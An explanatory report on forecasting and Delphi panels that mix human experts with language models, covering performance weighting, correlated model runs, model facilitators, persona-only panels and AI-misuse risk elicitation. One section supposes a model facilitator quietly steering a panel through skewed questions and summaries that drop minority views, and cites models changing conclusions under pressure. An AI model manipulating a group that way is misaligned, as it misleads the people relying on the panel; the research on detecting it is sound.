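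Luck also strongly affects who that person is. An expert whose ranges contain the truth 80% of the time in the long run has about a one in five chance of missing on two or fewer of 20 questions, and about the same chance of missing on six or more. The same skill can therefore produce scores that differ tenfold. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) cites an estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. Almost no panel could ask that many questions.

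*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) lists two older objections to the model. The weights depend heavily on which test questions the analyst chooses, and the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule, meaning one that gives forecasters their best expected result when they report what they really believe. The paper itself addresses the possibility that test questions may depend on one another, which the critics had left out. If five of the 20 questions concern oil prices, one surprise in the oil market could make an expert miss all five.

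Even so, performance weights usually gave better calibrated and more informative results than equal weights in an analysis of 322 experts in 63 professional studies, cited by Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021) in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*. Most of this evidence comes from test questions, because the answers to the real questions seldom arrive in time to check the experts' estimates. Williams and colleagues also review some less favourable comparisons. In one, Cooke's weights produced narrower but less well calibrated forecasts than equal weights, and in another the two performed similarly. In their own small study, for a clinical trial of a test for motor neurone disease, SHELF's group discussion did better than either set of weights.

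Wilson and colleagues also used 45 past studies to test an alternative method that needs no test questions. It groups experts who have similar reasons and accounts for their errors being similar too. It beat both equal weights and Cooke's model on a logarithmic score. They were testing their own method, but the result suggests that knowing which experts share information can be as useful as knowing which ones did well on a test.

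### Performance weights for language models

Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, adapted Cooke's idea to panels made up only of language models. Each model gave probabilities for the options in multiple-choice questions. The researchers weighted each model in proportion to e^(−log loss) on a fifth of the questions in a subject, then tested the combined probabilities on the rest. This formula spreads weight much more evenly than Cooke's original. For example, two models with log losses of 0.3 and 0.6 get 57% and 43% of the weight.

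The table shows Brier scores on the harder of two sets of questions. Lower scores are better. These scores add up the errors on all the options, so they aren't comparable with those for yes/no forecasts.

| Panel | Best single model | Equal weights | Weights from test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three strong models | 0.233 | 0.225 | 0.201 |
| The same three and four others of varying quality | 0.231 | 0.277 | 0.231 |

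In the larger panel, weighting recovered most of the performance lost with equal weights, but the result was only as good as the best single model and worse than the weighted panel of three. Leaving out the four other models would have worked better than including them with lower weights.

The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a public benchmark, and the models may have seen the answers during training. A model that has memorized an answer can be confident and right even if it judges uncertainty poorly, so weights based on these questions could reward memorization. That would be a serious fault in a forecasting panel, because most of the weight would go to a model whose memorized answers don't cover future events.

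### Test questions that are fair to a model

The classical model requires that experts don't know the answers to the calibration questions. Obscure questions are usually enough to ensure this with people, but a model may have been trained on the source. It may also find the answer through search, and as Murphy's leaking screen showed, blocking every source is difficult.

The best solution is to ask about future events. Hanea and colleagues recommend using data that will become available soon after the elicitation, and Williams and colleagues report a similar preference for predictions over questions about the past. For the gasoline panel, the facilitator could ask in February about refinery output, crude oil stocks, diesel prices and tanker arrivals in the first half of March. Four weekly gasoline prices would be easier to collect, but they move together, so they would count as little more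 than one question.

If the panel can't wait, the next best choice is past events from after the model's training cutoff, with search switched off or limited to older pages. Turning search off is fair only if the model will also work without it on the real questions, because otherwise the test measures a weaker forecaster than the one on the panel. An organisation could also use its own unpublished figures, provided nobody on the panel has seen them.

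The test questions should also have the same form as the real ones. Hanea and colleagues see no reason to believe that skill at one kind of task carries over to another, so a score for estimating price ranges is poor evidence of how well someone estimates the probability of war. The facilitator should test the exact version of the model that will join the panel, with the same prompt and tools.

### Ten runs are not ten experts

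A facilitator who runs a model ten times might enter all ten forecasts alongside those of the five analysts. If the ten runs on the original gasoline question are all close to 75%, the median of the 15 forecasts is also about 75%, whatever the analysts said. The combined forecast then appears to draw on five people's judgment when the model's runs alone determine it.

If n forecasts are equally accurate and every pair has an error correlation of r, averaging them reduces the squared error as much as averaging this number of unrelated forecasts:

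effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With ten runs and a correlation of 0.8, the effective number of independent runs is 10 ÷ 8.2, or about 1.2. More runs would hardly help, because the effective number cannot exceed 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25.

People's errors are correlated too. Wilson and colleagues point to studies that found strong correlations between experts' judgments. If the correlation between the five analysts is 0.5, they are equivalent to about 1.7 independent forecasters. If each run is as accurate as each analyst, and the people's errors are unrelated to the model's, the best share for the model is 1.2 ÷ (1.2 + 1.7), or about 42%. The model would get 67% if every run were counted separately, and 17% if it were counted as one member out of six.

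### Different models and larger teams

Copies of one model add little, so an organisation that wants more machine forecasts should look for models with different errors. Aitchison and colleagues, who work at the forecasting company Mantic, tested this on 113 yes/no questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament. They used Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a smaller open model they had trained to forecast. They scored every way of dividing five forecasts among the five models, with at most three from any one.

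The best team combined two forecasts from the specially trained model with one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. Grok was only third in accuracy on its own, but it was the hardest to replace. The best team without it scored about 1.7 points lower, on a scale where always forecasting 50% scores 0 and perfect forecasts score 100. Leaving out the specially trained model lowered the score by about 0.6 points. GPT-5 and Gemini made such similar forecasts that leaving out either one lowered the score by less than 0.1 points.

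The study allowed at most three forecasts per model, so it couldn't test whether a team of five from a single model would be best. Aitchison and colleagues also chose the best of 101 teams on the same questions they used to score it, and they give no confidence intervals, so the small differences could easily be luck. However, a separate test without the limit supports the main point. Mixing GPT-5 and Gemini improved on the better of the two by at most 0.6 points, while adding the specially trained model gave an improvement of about 2.7 points.

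Metaculus has tested much larger teams. In the summer of 2026, a team of the ten best bots scored −0.26 against its professional forecasters, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08. Wilson reports that teams of 30 or more did worse than the top ten. The pattern was similar in the spring tournament, where the best bot alone scored −4.51, teams of two to ten scored around −2, and larger teams gradually got worse.

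The two-forecaster formula suggests why. Taking a plain average of a forecaster and a weaker one improves on the better forecaster only if the weaker one's errors are not too much larger or too similar. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the spread of the weaker forecaster's errors can be up to 46% larger than the better one's. At a correlation of 0.8, the limit is 11%. Many bots use the same few language models and read the same news, so their errors are probably highly correlated, and most of the 274 bots were well behind the leaders. An organisation with dozens of bots to choose from should use a few accurate ones that run on different models.

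### One capped share for the model

A simple rule prevents the number of runs from determining the model's influence:

1. Take the median of the last estimates that people made before seeing the model's forecast.
2. Average all the runs of each model. If there are several models, average their results to get one machine forecast.
3. Combine the people's forecast and the machine forecast with a weight fixed before anyone sees the numbers. Start with one half each.
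4. Change the weight only when the panel has a long record with the same kind of question, and then move only halfway from one half to the estimated best weight. Don't let the machine share exceed two-thirds.

Nobody has tested this exact rule on a hybrid panel, and both the halfway move and the two-thirds cap are matters of judgment. In the gasoline example, they widen the spread only slightly. If the estimated best weight is 0.70, the rule gives the model 0.60, and the combined spread is 13.7 cents instead of 13.6. Even at a correlation of 0.75, when the people add nothing, giving the model two-thirds of the weight produces a spread of 15.6 cents, compared with 15.0 for the model alone. The rule also leaves the people enough weight to limit the damage if a new version of the model is worse than the old one or a question is unlike any in the model's record. If a long record shows that the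 people add nothing, the organisation should stop paying for their estimates.

The facilitator also has to decide how to group an analyst's estimate if the analyst first asked the panel's model for a forecast. Wilson and colleagues group experts by their reasons, so under their approach the estimate belongs with the model's if both rely on the same evidence. Grouping it with the people's estimates instead would give the model's forecast part of their weight as well as its own.

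On the original gasoline question, running the model a hundred times instead of ten would make its 75% estimate slightly more stable, but its share of the combined forecast would still be one half.

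## Using models as facilitator or as the whole panel

Capping the model's share limits the effect of its estimates on the forecast. The cap doesn't limit the influence of a model that writes the questions or summarises the reasons, because a facilitator gives no estimate. Researchers have tried models as facilitators, and some have replaced the whole panel with models.

### How a facilitator can steer a panel

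The table shows how a model could push the gasoline panel in one direction while doing each of a facilitator's usual tasks.

| Task | How it could steer the panel |
|---|---|
| Drafting questions | Four background questions concern supply cuts and one concerns weak demand, so the analysts mostly research reasons for a price rise |
| Checking wording | The model overlooks an ambiguity because it has settled on one reading, and some analysts answer a different question |
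| Summarising reasons | The summary omits the tanker data because only one analyst mentioned it |
| Prompting silent members | The model asks the analysts at 30% and 40% to say more, but not the one at 80% |
| Revising statements | "Refinery outages will push the price above $4.00" becomes "Refinery outages could affect prices", which everyone can accept |

Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, distinguish process interventions, such as keeping time and managing who speaks, from content interventions, such as recommending an option. They count helping the group to synthesise its information as process. In a Delphi round, however, the summary determines which facts the members see, so limiting a model to process interventions may not stop it from influencing the forecasts. If the summary leaves out the tanker data, the analyst who forecast 80% seems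 to have an extreme opinion and no reason for it.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) measured this kind of omission in 18 language models. The researchers collected 1,000 Americans' opinions on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI was changing their lives. A program trained on human ratings scored, from 0 to 1, how well each model's summary captured each opinion. Opinions from people who thought most Americans disagreed with them scored lower, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. Opinions with unusual content scored 0.03 to 0.04 lower on average. When the researchers split the opinions at random instead, the difference was only 0.001 to 0.002.

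The gaps are modest, and the scoring program agreed only moderately with human raters. A model is also probably less likely to omit an opinion when it summarises six instead of 1,000. But an unusual opinion may be the most valuable one on a forecasting panel.

An entry's position can also affect how well a model's summary represents it. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) reports that models under-represent some speakers in a debate depending on when they speak, and that summarising in stages reduces the problem. A facilitator could therefore shuffle the entries and have the model summarise each one separately before combining the summaries.

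### Two experiments with model facilitators

Two randomised experiments tested models that prompted and summarised during live group chats. In both, each member had some facts that nobody else had, and the group could identify the best option only by pooling what they knew.

Alsobay and colleagues had 281 groups of five choose a host city for a sports event. In some groups, GPT-4o posted every 90 seconds, encouraging everyone to contribute and keeping a list of pros and cons. These groups shared more information than groups without a facilitator, because the least active members participated more. But neither the model nor a human facilitator had a significant effect on the final choice.

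Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, got a better result with 138 groups of three, who chose among three job candidates. GPT-5 summarised the discussion, nudged quiet members and argued for another candidate when a group seemed to be agreeing too soon. It had no access to the candidates' ratings. 56.5% of groups with the model unanimously chose the right candidate, compared with 32.6% of groups without it. The figure was the same whether the model wrote to the whole group or to each member privately.

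A difference between the tasks may explain the results. In the city task, every member's own facts favoured the same wrong city, whereas in the hiring task each member's facts favoured a different candidate, so one of the three initially favoured the right one. Encouraging agreement is more likely to help in the hiring task. The facilitated groups in Córdova and colleagues' experiment did send about 60% more messages agreeing on a candidate, and a choice counted as correct only if it was unanimous. Groups with private facilitators improved as much as the others without revealing significantly more of their private facts about the right candidate.

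Part of the gain may therefore come from agreement itself. That part would be of little use to a forecasting panel, which doesn't need its members to agree. A panel that uses a model in this role should check whether members share more facts, as well as whether their estimates converge.

### Revising statements about RNA medicines

Many medical Delphi panels vote on statements instead of estimating numbers, and the facilitator rewrites the statements that fail. Nello (2026), in *A Controlled Comparison of Human and AI-Assisted Automated Revision of Delphi Statements*, compared human and AI-assisted rewriting on 28 statements about RNA-based medicines. Nello randomly divided 50 clinicians, researchers and patient representatives into two groups. A statement passed if at least 75% of voters agreed with it.

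In the AI arm, one program looked for references in the panelists' comments and another summarised the supporting papers. A search tool then found relevant passages, and a third program rewrote the statement, with citations and a log of its changes. Two people who had helped develop the original statements checked every revision.

| | Human revision | AI-assisted revision |
|---|---|---|
| Passed in round 1 | 20 of 28 | 13 of 28 |
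| Sent for revision | 8 | 15 |
| Passed by round 2 | 26 of 28 | 24 of 28 |
| Revised statements that passed | 6 of 8 (75%) | 11 of 15 (73%) |

The pass rate rose by 39 percentage points in the AI arm and 21 in the human arm. The AI arm gained more only because more of its statements had failed at first, as its members were more critical even before any AI was involved. Failed statements later passed about equally often under the two methods.

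No group in the study voted again on the original wording, so we can't tell how many statements would have passed without revision. A few votes could make the difference. One statement went from 7 of 16 votes to 12, just enough to pass. Nello concludes that AI assistance speeds up the work, but the study did not measure time or cost.

A higher pass rate also doesn't mean that the statements became more accurate, because a reviser can win votes by making a statement vaguer. The human checkers made only four small edits to the AI's text, three of which deleted a sentence beginning with "However". Such sentences usually contain a qualification, so even a small edit can change what the panel endorses. A forecasting panel can avoid this problem by finalizing the question and its resolution rule before the first estimate. If the wording proves faulty, the facilitator should issue a new question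 and collect new first-round estimates.

### Agreement with panels the model may have read about

In *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, Speed and Metwally (2025) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as an extra respondent alongside small expert panels led by a human facilitator. Google funded the study. In the first phase, they compared Gemini's answers with the published conclusions of six expert groups on subjects such as insomnia, concussion and back pain. They report full agreement on 38 of 40 propositions (95%), but the discussion section gives 84% of 32 items, and the appendix lists 53 items, of which 46 (87%) were fully aligned.

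Whichever figure is right, Gemini 2.5 Pro may have been trained on the expert groups' conclusions, which were published between 2012 and 2024, before the model existed. The researchers told it to use only public sources from before each group's work, but that can't remove what a model learned in training. On concussion, Gemini did not name an assessment tool that appeared just after the cutoff. This suggests that it followed the instruction at least on the surface, but its answers could still reflect the panel's conclusions.

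The test would be easy even for a model with no such memory. The human groups had agreed with 52 of the 53 statements in the appendix, so a program that always answered "agree" would have matched their direction 52 times. Gemini matched it 51 times. This shows that Gemini can report mainstream medical opinion, which makes it useful for preparing a briefing, but not that it would have reached the same conclusions before the experts did.

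In the second phase, six newly recruited sleep specialists answered the 20 insomnia questions, and Gemini matched the direction of their majority on 19. The exception was a question about a newer class of sleeping drug, which Gemini endorsed without qualification while the specialists were divided. Only the specialists gave reasons based on experience and practicality. Gemini can't have read these specialists' answers, but it may have read the earlier panel's conclusions on the same questions.

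The third phase used Gemini alongside two panels of six experienced coaches and academics, who answered questions about endurance and strength training. Both panels reached consensus on more than 90% of items, but there was only one round and no comparison panel without Gemini. On 94 of the 159 strength items, the experts' ratings varied and the facilitator judged their written reasons to be compatible. The same facilitator developed the questionnaire with Gemini's help and decided whether Gemini's answers matched the experts'. Speed and Metwally recommend testing the method with other facilitators, which seems essential because so much of the result depends on one person's judgment.

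### Scalable Delphi, step by step

A fairer test uses results that appeared after the model's training data ended. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, did this for most of their tests of a panel with no people at all. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Give one language model five personas, which are descriptions of invented experts. For cybersecurity questions, these include a malware analyst, a compliance officer and a former intelligence analyst.
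2. Give each persona the question and the evidence, and collect a private estimate with reasons.
3. Have the model, acting as mediator, write an unattributed summary of the estimates, the main arguments on each side and the points of disagreement.
4. Show every persona the summary, ask it to revise or confirm its estimate, and average the answers.

In the first test, the researchers asked GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 to predict how often various AI agents had succeeded on three sets of hacking and security tasks. They hid one result at a time and gave the models the others. The correlation between predicted and actual success rates ranged from 0.87 to 0.95, or from 0.91 to 0.98 in a later version of the paper.

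Those correlations are high, but on one of the three sets, simply predicting the average for each type of task already gave a correlation of 0.79. The high correlations also come from the personas' first estimates, so they can't show whether the summary and revision helped.

The models are less likely to have relied on memory here. Two of the three sets came out after their training data ended. When the researchers asked the models to recall the older set's results without any context, the average error was 13 to 19 percentage points, compared with under 5 in the actual test. When the researchers instead hid the names and descriptions of the agents and tasks, the correlation on that set fell to about zero or below, so the models were using that information.

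The second test used the full procedure to repeat a study in which two human panels had estimated how likely an attacker was to develop working malware with help from AI models of different abilities. The GPT-5.1 panel differed from the first human panel by an average of 5.0 percentage points, while the two human panels differed from each other by 16.6. The GPT-5.1 panel was therefore at least 11.6 points from the second human panel. The Opus panel differed from the first human panel by 12.8 points, in the opposite direction from the second human panel, so it may have been almost 30 points from the second. When human panels disagree this much, a model can easily be close to one of them, and nobody knows which human panel was right.

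A panel that couldn't predict measurable quantities, or that ignored relevant evidence, would be unfit for use, but passing these tests doesn't prove that its estimates of unmeasurable quantities are right. Lorenz and Fritz therefore describe the evidence as partial validation and say that researchers should test the method in other fields before using it widely there.

### Whether personas supply diversity

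The personas are meant to keep one model from repeating the same narrow range of answers. Lorenz and Fritz tested this by replacing the five specialists with five identical superforecaster personas. The choice of personas made little difference, changing the panel's estimates by an average of 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Opus. They conclude that the Delphi structure matters more than the personas' knowledge, but this comparison can't show that because both versions used the same structure.

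Their later version compares the spread between personas with the spread between the underlying models. In the first round, the spread was 2.4 points between personas and 4.8 between models. After the mediator's summary, it was 0.5 between personas and 4.4 between models. Most of the small variety the personas had added disappeared after one round of feedback.

The choice of model mattered much more on one question in another cybersecurity study. Panels estimated how many groups would carry out a type of attack if they had a very capable AI model, starting from a baseline of 10. The median estimate was 27 for the GPT-5.1 panel, 175 for the Opus panel and 30 for the human experts. Both model panels gave the same kinds of reason for a limit on the number, such as law enforcement and a saturated market, so their written reasons didn't explain the difference.

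A much larger study found even less variety. Iadisernia and Camassa (2025), in *Prompting for Policy*, gave GPT-4o 2,368 economics-related personas and had it answer 50 rounds of the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. The personas were no more accurate than 100 runs without a persona. Their forecasts of the next year's inflation had a typical standard deviation of 0.041 percentage points, compared with 0.243 for the human forecasters. In a typical round, the middle half of the personas all gave the same number, so treating them as 2,368 independent economists would make the next year's inflation seem almost certain.

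An earlier study of the equivalent US survey, cited by Iadisernia and Camassa, found that detailed personas modelled on real forecasters did improve accuracy. Personas may therefore help on some tasks, but panel organisers can't assume that they provide independent opinions.

Personas can also share a misreading. One question in Lorenz and Fritz's tests was about the average ransom from a cyberattack. According to the background sheet, 30% of victims paid, and those who did paid $550,000. The wording was unclear about whether the average should include victims who paid nothing. The human experts started from $550,000, which was the intended reading. In both model panels, four of the five personas multiplied the two figures and started from about $165,000.

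The mediator then told the Opus panel that the mean was $254,000 and that one expert was "notably higher". That expert was the only persona that had read the question as intended, but it cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000, saying the estimate was an outlier. The mediator had little chance of explaining the misunderstanding, because the other personas never mentioned the multiplication in their written reasons. In the GPT-5.1 panel, the persona that had read the question as intended kept its answer and suggested that the others had understood it differently. When the researchers clarified the wording, every persona's first estimate was within 6% of $550,000.

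### When a panel of models is worth running

The strongest argument for these panels is that they are fast and cheap. A human Delphi with three rounds typically takes three to four months, according to Lorenz and Fritz. Their GPT-5.1 panel repeated the malware study in five minutes for $1.69. A large risk model may need hundreds of estimates, and few organisations would convene experts for each one. A model's rough estimate, with its reasons on record, can be better than a number one employee made up.

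A panel of models can also answer the same question repeatedly with one piece of evidence added or removed. Lorenz and Fritz did this with a study of melting ice sheets. Including recent measurements lowered the panel's median estimates of sea-level rise by about 20%. Lorenz and Fritz don't claim that 20% was the right amount, but an organisation can use such tests to find which evidence affects its estimates most.

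Some evidence suggests that the procedure can also improve forecasts. Nello describes DeLLMphi, a system that gives each copy of a model different examples of superforecasters' work and has the copies revise their forecasts after feedback from a mediator. On some ForecastBench questions, DeLLMphi beat other ways of using language models and closed about a quarter of the gap between the public and superforecasters.

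However, a panel should count five personas of one model as one member, just as it would repeated runs, and none of them can supply unpublished information like the tanker data. The danger is greatest on questions that never resolve, where nobody will discover a mistake and the phrase "expert panel" gives the result unearned authority. An organisation should therefore label the result as a model's estimate.

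Using different models should provide more real variety than using copies of one model, and mixed groups did better when models discussed questions. Khan and Prithula's *(Ψ) PSI-Delphi* proposes a panel of Gemini 3 Pro, ChatGPT 5.2 and DeepSeek v3, and applies it to the ethical question of how much protection students, data and institutions each deserve. That question has no measurable answer, so agreement between the models would show only that they share a view.

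Their procedure does include a safeguard that suits any panel. Each model must restate the question in its own words before giving a score, and models that misunderstand it can't take part. On the ransom question, this step might have revealed the two readings before anyone gave an estimate. The facilitator should then correct the wording for everyone, because a member who seems to have misunderstood an ambiguous question may be right.

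### Checking a model's summary

Three checks can limit a model's influence as facilitator, though nobody seems to have tested them together on a hybrid panel.

The facilitator should publish members' raw reasons beside the summary. Khan and Prithula pass on every justification word for word and replace only the names. If six members write 50 words each, the full list is only 300 words, and the panel may not need a summary. However, members may recognise one another's style, or the model's. Where anonymity matters more, the facilitator can circulate lightly edited entries and publish the originals after the final estimates.

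**Members should approve the wording of their own arguments.** The analyst at 80% would notice at once if the tanker data were missing from the summary. While doing so, each member should see only their own entry, or approval will become an unrecorded round of discussion. Because members can't tell from their own entry whether the others got more space, this check works best together with the first.

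**The facilitator should run two summarisers and compare their summaries.** The models should come from different developers and receive the entries in different orders. If only one summary mentions the tanker data, the facilitator knows to check the entries for it. But both summaries may leave out the same thing. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) cites research showing that systems can suppress minority views even when their summaries are similar in meaning. A person should therefore mark the main fact in each raw entry and check that it appears in the summary the panel receives.

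## Adapting the procedure to strategic analysis

The gasoline question is easy to score because it includes a specific price and month, and the answer is known within weeks. Governments and companies often need answers to harder questions. Suppose a delivery company asks the panel, "Should we replace our gasoline vans with electric ones?" The question leaves out how many vans to replace and by when, and part of the answer depends on what the company itself does. The savings would take years to appear, and if the company keeps its old vans, nobody will learn how the electric ones would have performed. Answering the question also requires deciding what the company ought to care about, and a good forecasting record gives nobody special authority on that.

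### From a strategic question to a forecast

The facilitator can start by separating the parts that have a true answer from those that don't. Suppose each van burns 1,500 gallons a year, and an electric van costs $5,500 a year in electricity and extra purchase cost. Replacing one van then saves

1,500 × gasoline price − $5,500

a year, which is positive if gasoline costs more than $3.67 a gallon. A large part of the vague question has become one that the panel can forecast: will gasoline average more than $3.67 over the next five years?

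Some directors may also want to pay for cleaner air. If the board would pay $750 per van per year for it, the break-even price falls from $3.67 to $3.17. Suppose the panel puts the chance of an average price above $3.67 at 60% and above $3.17 at 80%. Two directors can accept both forecasts and still vote differently because they value clean air differently. If the facilitator had asked the analysts whether to buy the vans, a disagreement about the value of clean air could have looked like one about prices.

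| Part of the question | Who answers it | When the answer arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Average gasoline price over five years | Panel | In five years |
| Gasoline price next December | Panel, as an early test of its price forecasts | Next December |
| If the company orders 500 vans, will at least 450 arrive within a year? | Panel | In a year, but only if the company orders them |
| How much to pay for cleaner air | Board | Never, because it isn't a forecast |
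| How large a loss to risk | Board | Never, because it isn't a forecast |

The facilitator should also keep the board's preferences out of the model's prompt. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested 14 leading models on data with known correct conclusions. The models that were most often right under neutral conditions were often the most likely to change their conclusions when pushed towards a particular answer. Mentioning the board's enthusiasm for electric vans could therefore distort even a very capable model's estimate.

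The question about deliveries is conditional, and AI still trails top superforecasters on conditional questions. But a model can work through far more combinations of background conditions than a person can. Ten yes/no conditions, such as whether a subsidy survives, make 1,024 combinations, and a model could forecast the result of buying the vans in each. At least one company is trying something like this, though Alexander says there are no studies of how well it works.

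### Ranking new ventures

Choosing among new products is closer to strategy than forecasting next month's gasoline price is. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) had people and language models rank 30 American technology projects by how much money they would raise on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site. Fundraising was still under way, so nobody could look up the final totals, which ranged from $10 to $481,926. The people and the models used the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words each. The models compared the projects in pairs, as did 346 managers, who divided the comparisons among themselves. Three investors with business-school training each ranked all 30 projects.

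The table shows how closely each ranking matched the order by money raised. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they have no relationship.

| Ranking | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Best model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.74 |
| Best investor | 0.45 |
| Managers' combined ranking | 0.19 |
| Best investor and best model combined | 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini combined | 0.77 |

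Gemini ranked 79% of pairs correctly, compared with 67% for the best investor. Its lead over the managers was clearly significant, but its lead over the best investor fell just short of significance (p = 0.063). The researchers identified the best model and the best investor only after seeing the results, so luck probably raised both scores. Gemini was again among the strongest models on a second set of 26 projects.

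Combining the best investor's ranking with the best model's gave a worse ranking than the model's alone. If two rankings have correlations a and b with the outcome, and r with each other, their average has a correlation of about (a + b) ÷ √(2 + 2r) with the outcome. For this pair, that equals 0.67 when r is 0.58, the top of the range that Csaszar and colleagues report between the investors and the best models. If r had been 0.2, the bottom of that range, the combination would have scored about 0.77. The investor's ranking apparently lowered the score because it was both less accurate than the model's and too similar to it.

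The choice of score also matters. The managers' overall ranking was not significantly better than chance, but the five projects they ranked highest raised 85% as much as the true top five, compared with 50% for the best investor's five. Someone who could back only five projects would have done better to follow the managers.

The researchers combined finished rankings, so the tournament provides little evidence about panels whose members interact. The investors never saw the model's reasons or explained their own. Everyone had the same summaries, so they had few private facts to share. Discussion might have corrected some of the model's mistakes or led it to abandon good judgments. The result does show that an organisation shouldn't automatically average people's estimates with those of a much more accurate model.

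Csaszar and colleagues also list settings they didn't test: competitors who react to a decision, longer time horizons, and results that depend on the organisation's own performance. People may have an advantage in the last setting. The delivery company's staff know whether its depots could charge 500 vans overnight, and a model would need that information from them.

### Dividing a cyberattack into factors

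Some strategic questions concern dangers with little history to learn from. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide the risk that criminals will use AI for cyberattacks into four factors:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

They then divide the probability of success into steps, such as getting into a network and moving through it. Smaller steps are easier to estimate and show where experts disagree. But a list of steps can miss routes that an expert would have allowed for in an overall estimate, and experts who imagine different routes may give estimates that don't fit together. Murray and colleagues therefore leave a step whole if choosing its sub-steps would add more error than it removes.

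The facilitator also has to keep each expert's estimates together. Suppose one expert expects 100 attacks with a 10% success rate and another expects 20 attacks with a 50% success rate. Both expect 10 successful attacks. If the facilitator averages the attack counts and success rates separately, the panel gets 60 attacks with a 30% success rate, or 18 successes, which neither expert believes. Murray and colleagues avoid this by running a simulation that draws all its estimates from one expert at a time, which also preserves the experts' disagreement in the final result.

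Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to ransomware attacks on small companies. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached agreed to take part. The experts followed the IDEA protocol, with superforecasters leading the discussion online. Each expert had to estimate ten factors at five levels of AI ability, giving 50 best guesses per round, with ranges and reasons.

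Even after the discussion, the experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 100% and a quantity has no such limit. Because the four factors are multiplied to estimate total damage, disagreements about them compound. If one expert's estimate of each factor is twice another's, their estimates of total damage differ by a factor of 16.

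The researchers also checked whether experts who were far from the group average gave wider ranges, as they might if disagreement made them less certain. The correlation between distance and width varied from 0.08 to 0.8. A low correlation can mean that the experts are overconfident, or that they know something the others don't, like the analyst with the tanker data.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the same questions while playing five invented experts. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. If all three quantities in the formula were 70% lower, the total would be about 37 times smaller. The model also sometimes assigned a lower risk to a more capable AI, which makes little sense when the more capable AI can do everything the other can. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures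 yet.

### Two groups that settled on different answers

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier pilot and gives each expert's estimates before and after discussion. The experts estimated how likely a criminal group was to create working malware with an AI model's help, given the hardest security puzzle the model could solve. Without AI, the probability was 25%. The experts worked in two separate panels with the same materials, and Lorenz and Fritz later compared these two panels with their panels of models.

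| Fastest human team's time on the puzzle | Group A before | Group A after | Group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 27–35% | 28–29% | 25–75% | 25.5–30% |
| 42 minutes | 35–55% | 35–45% | 25–30% | 27–28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 30–50% | 32–45% | 30% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 40–60% | 55–60% | 32–35% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 65–75% | 70–75% | 37–38% | 38% |

On the four-hour puzzle, the range narrowed within both groups while the gap between their averages grew from 18 points to 25. Group A thought that an AI model able to solve such puzzles would greatly help criminals with few technical skills. Group B thought that real malware was much messier than an isolated puzzle. A client who had hired only one group would have seen close agreement and not known about the other group.

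By the last three puzzles, the figures came from only three experts in Group A and two in Group B. The pre-discussion estimates were also independent only for the first puzzle, because members had discussed earlier puzzles before estimating the later ones.

### Forecasts about a laboratory trial

In a larger study for the Forecasting Research Institute, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict what share of novices would complete three core laboratory tasks. The participants' estimates narrowed after they received both each other's forecasts and new evidence from a randomised trial. The trial, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), tested whether language models helped novices with laboratory work.

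| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters also estimated the risk that people would, by accident or on purpose, cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again after learning the trial's results and seeing each other's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%, and the range narrowed noticeably.

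The outcome in 2028 will do little to show who was right. If there is no outbreak, forecasts of 0.005% and 1% will both look accurate. The panel therefore has to judge the narrowing of the forecasts by how it happened.

### Learning or conformity

Parry and colleagues suggest that the trial's results and the other forecasts together produced the greater consensus. The study can't separate the two causes, but some of its figures suggest that the results alone were not enough. The 15 people who had predicted the trial best already had a good idea of its outcome, yet the middle half of their first estimates of the outbreak risk still ran from 0.01% to 0.725%.

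Six of the 15 best predictors lowered their outbreak estimate, as did 20 of the other 50, or 40% of each group. If people were simply learning from the trial, we would expect the other 50 to have lowered theirs more often, because the trial surprised them more. The groups are small, though, and even the best predictors may have expected more from the language models than the trial found.

A better design would randomly divide the forecasters into four groups:

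| | Don't see other forecasts | See other forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| **Don't see the trial's results** | Effect of answering again | Effect of the other forecasts |
| **See the trial's results** | Effect of the new evidence | Effect of both together |

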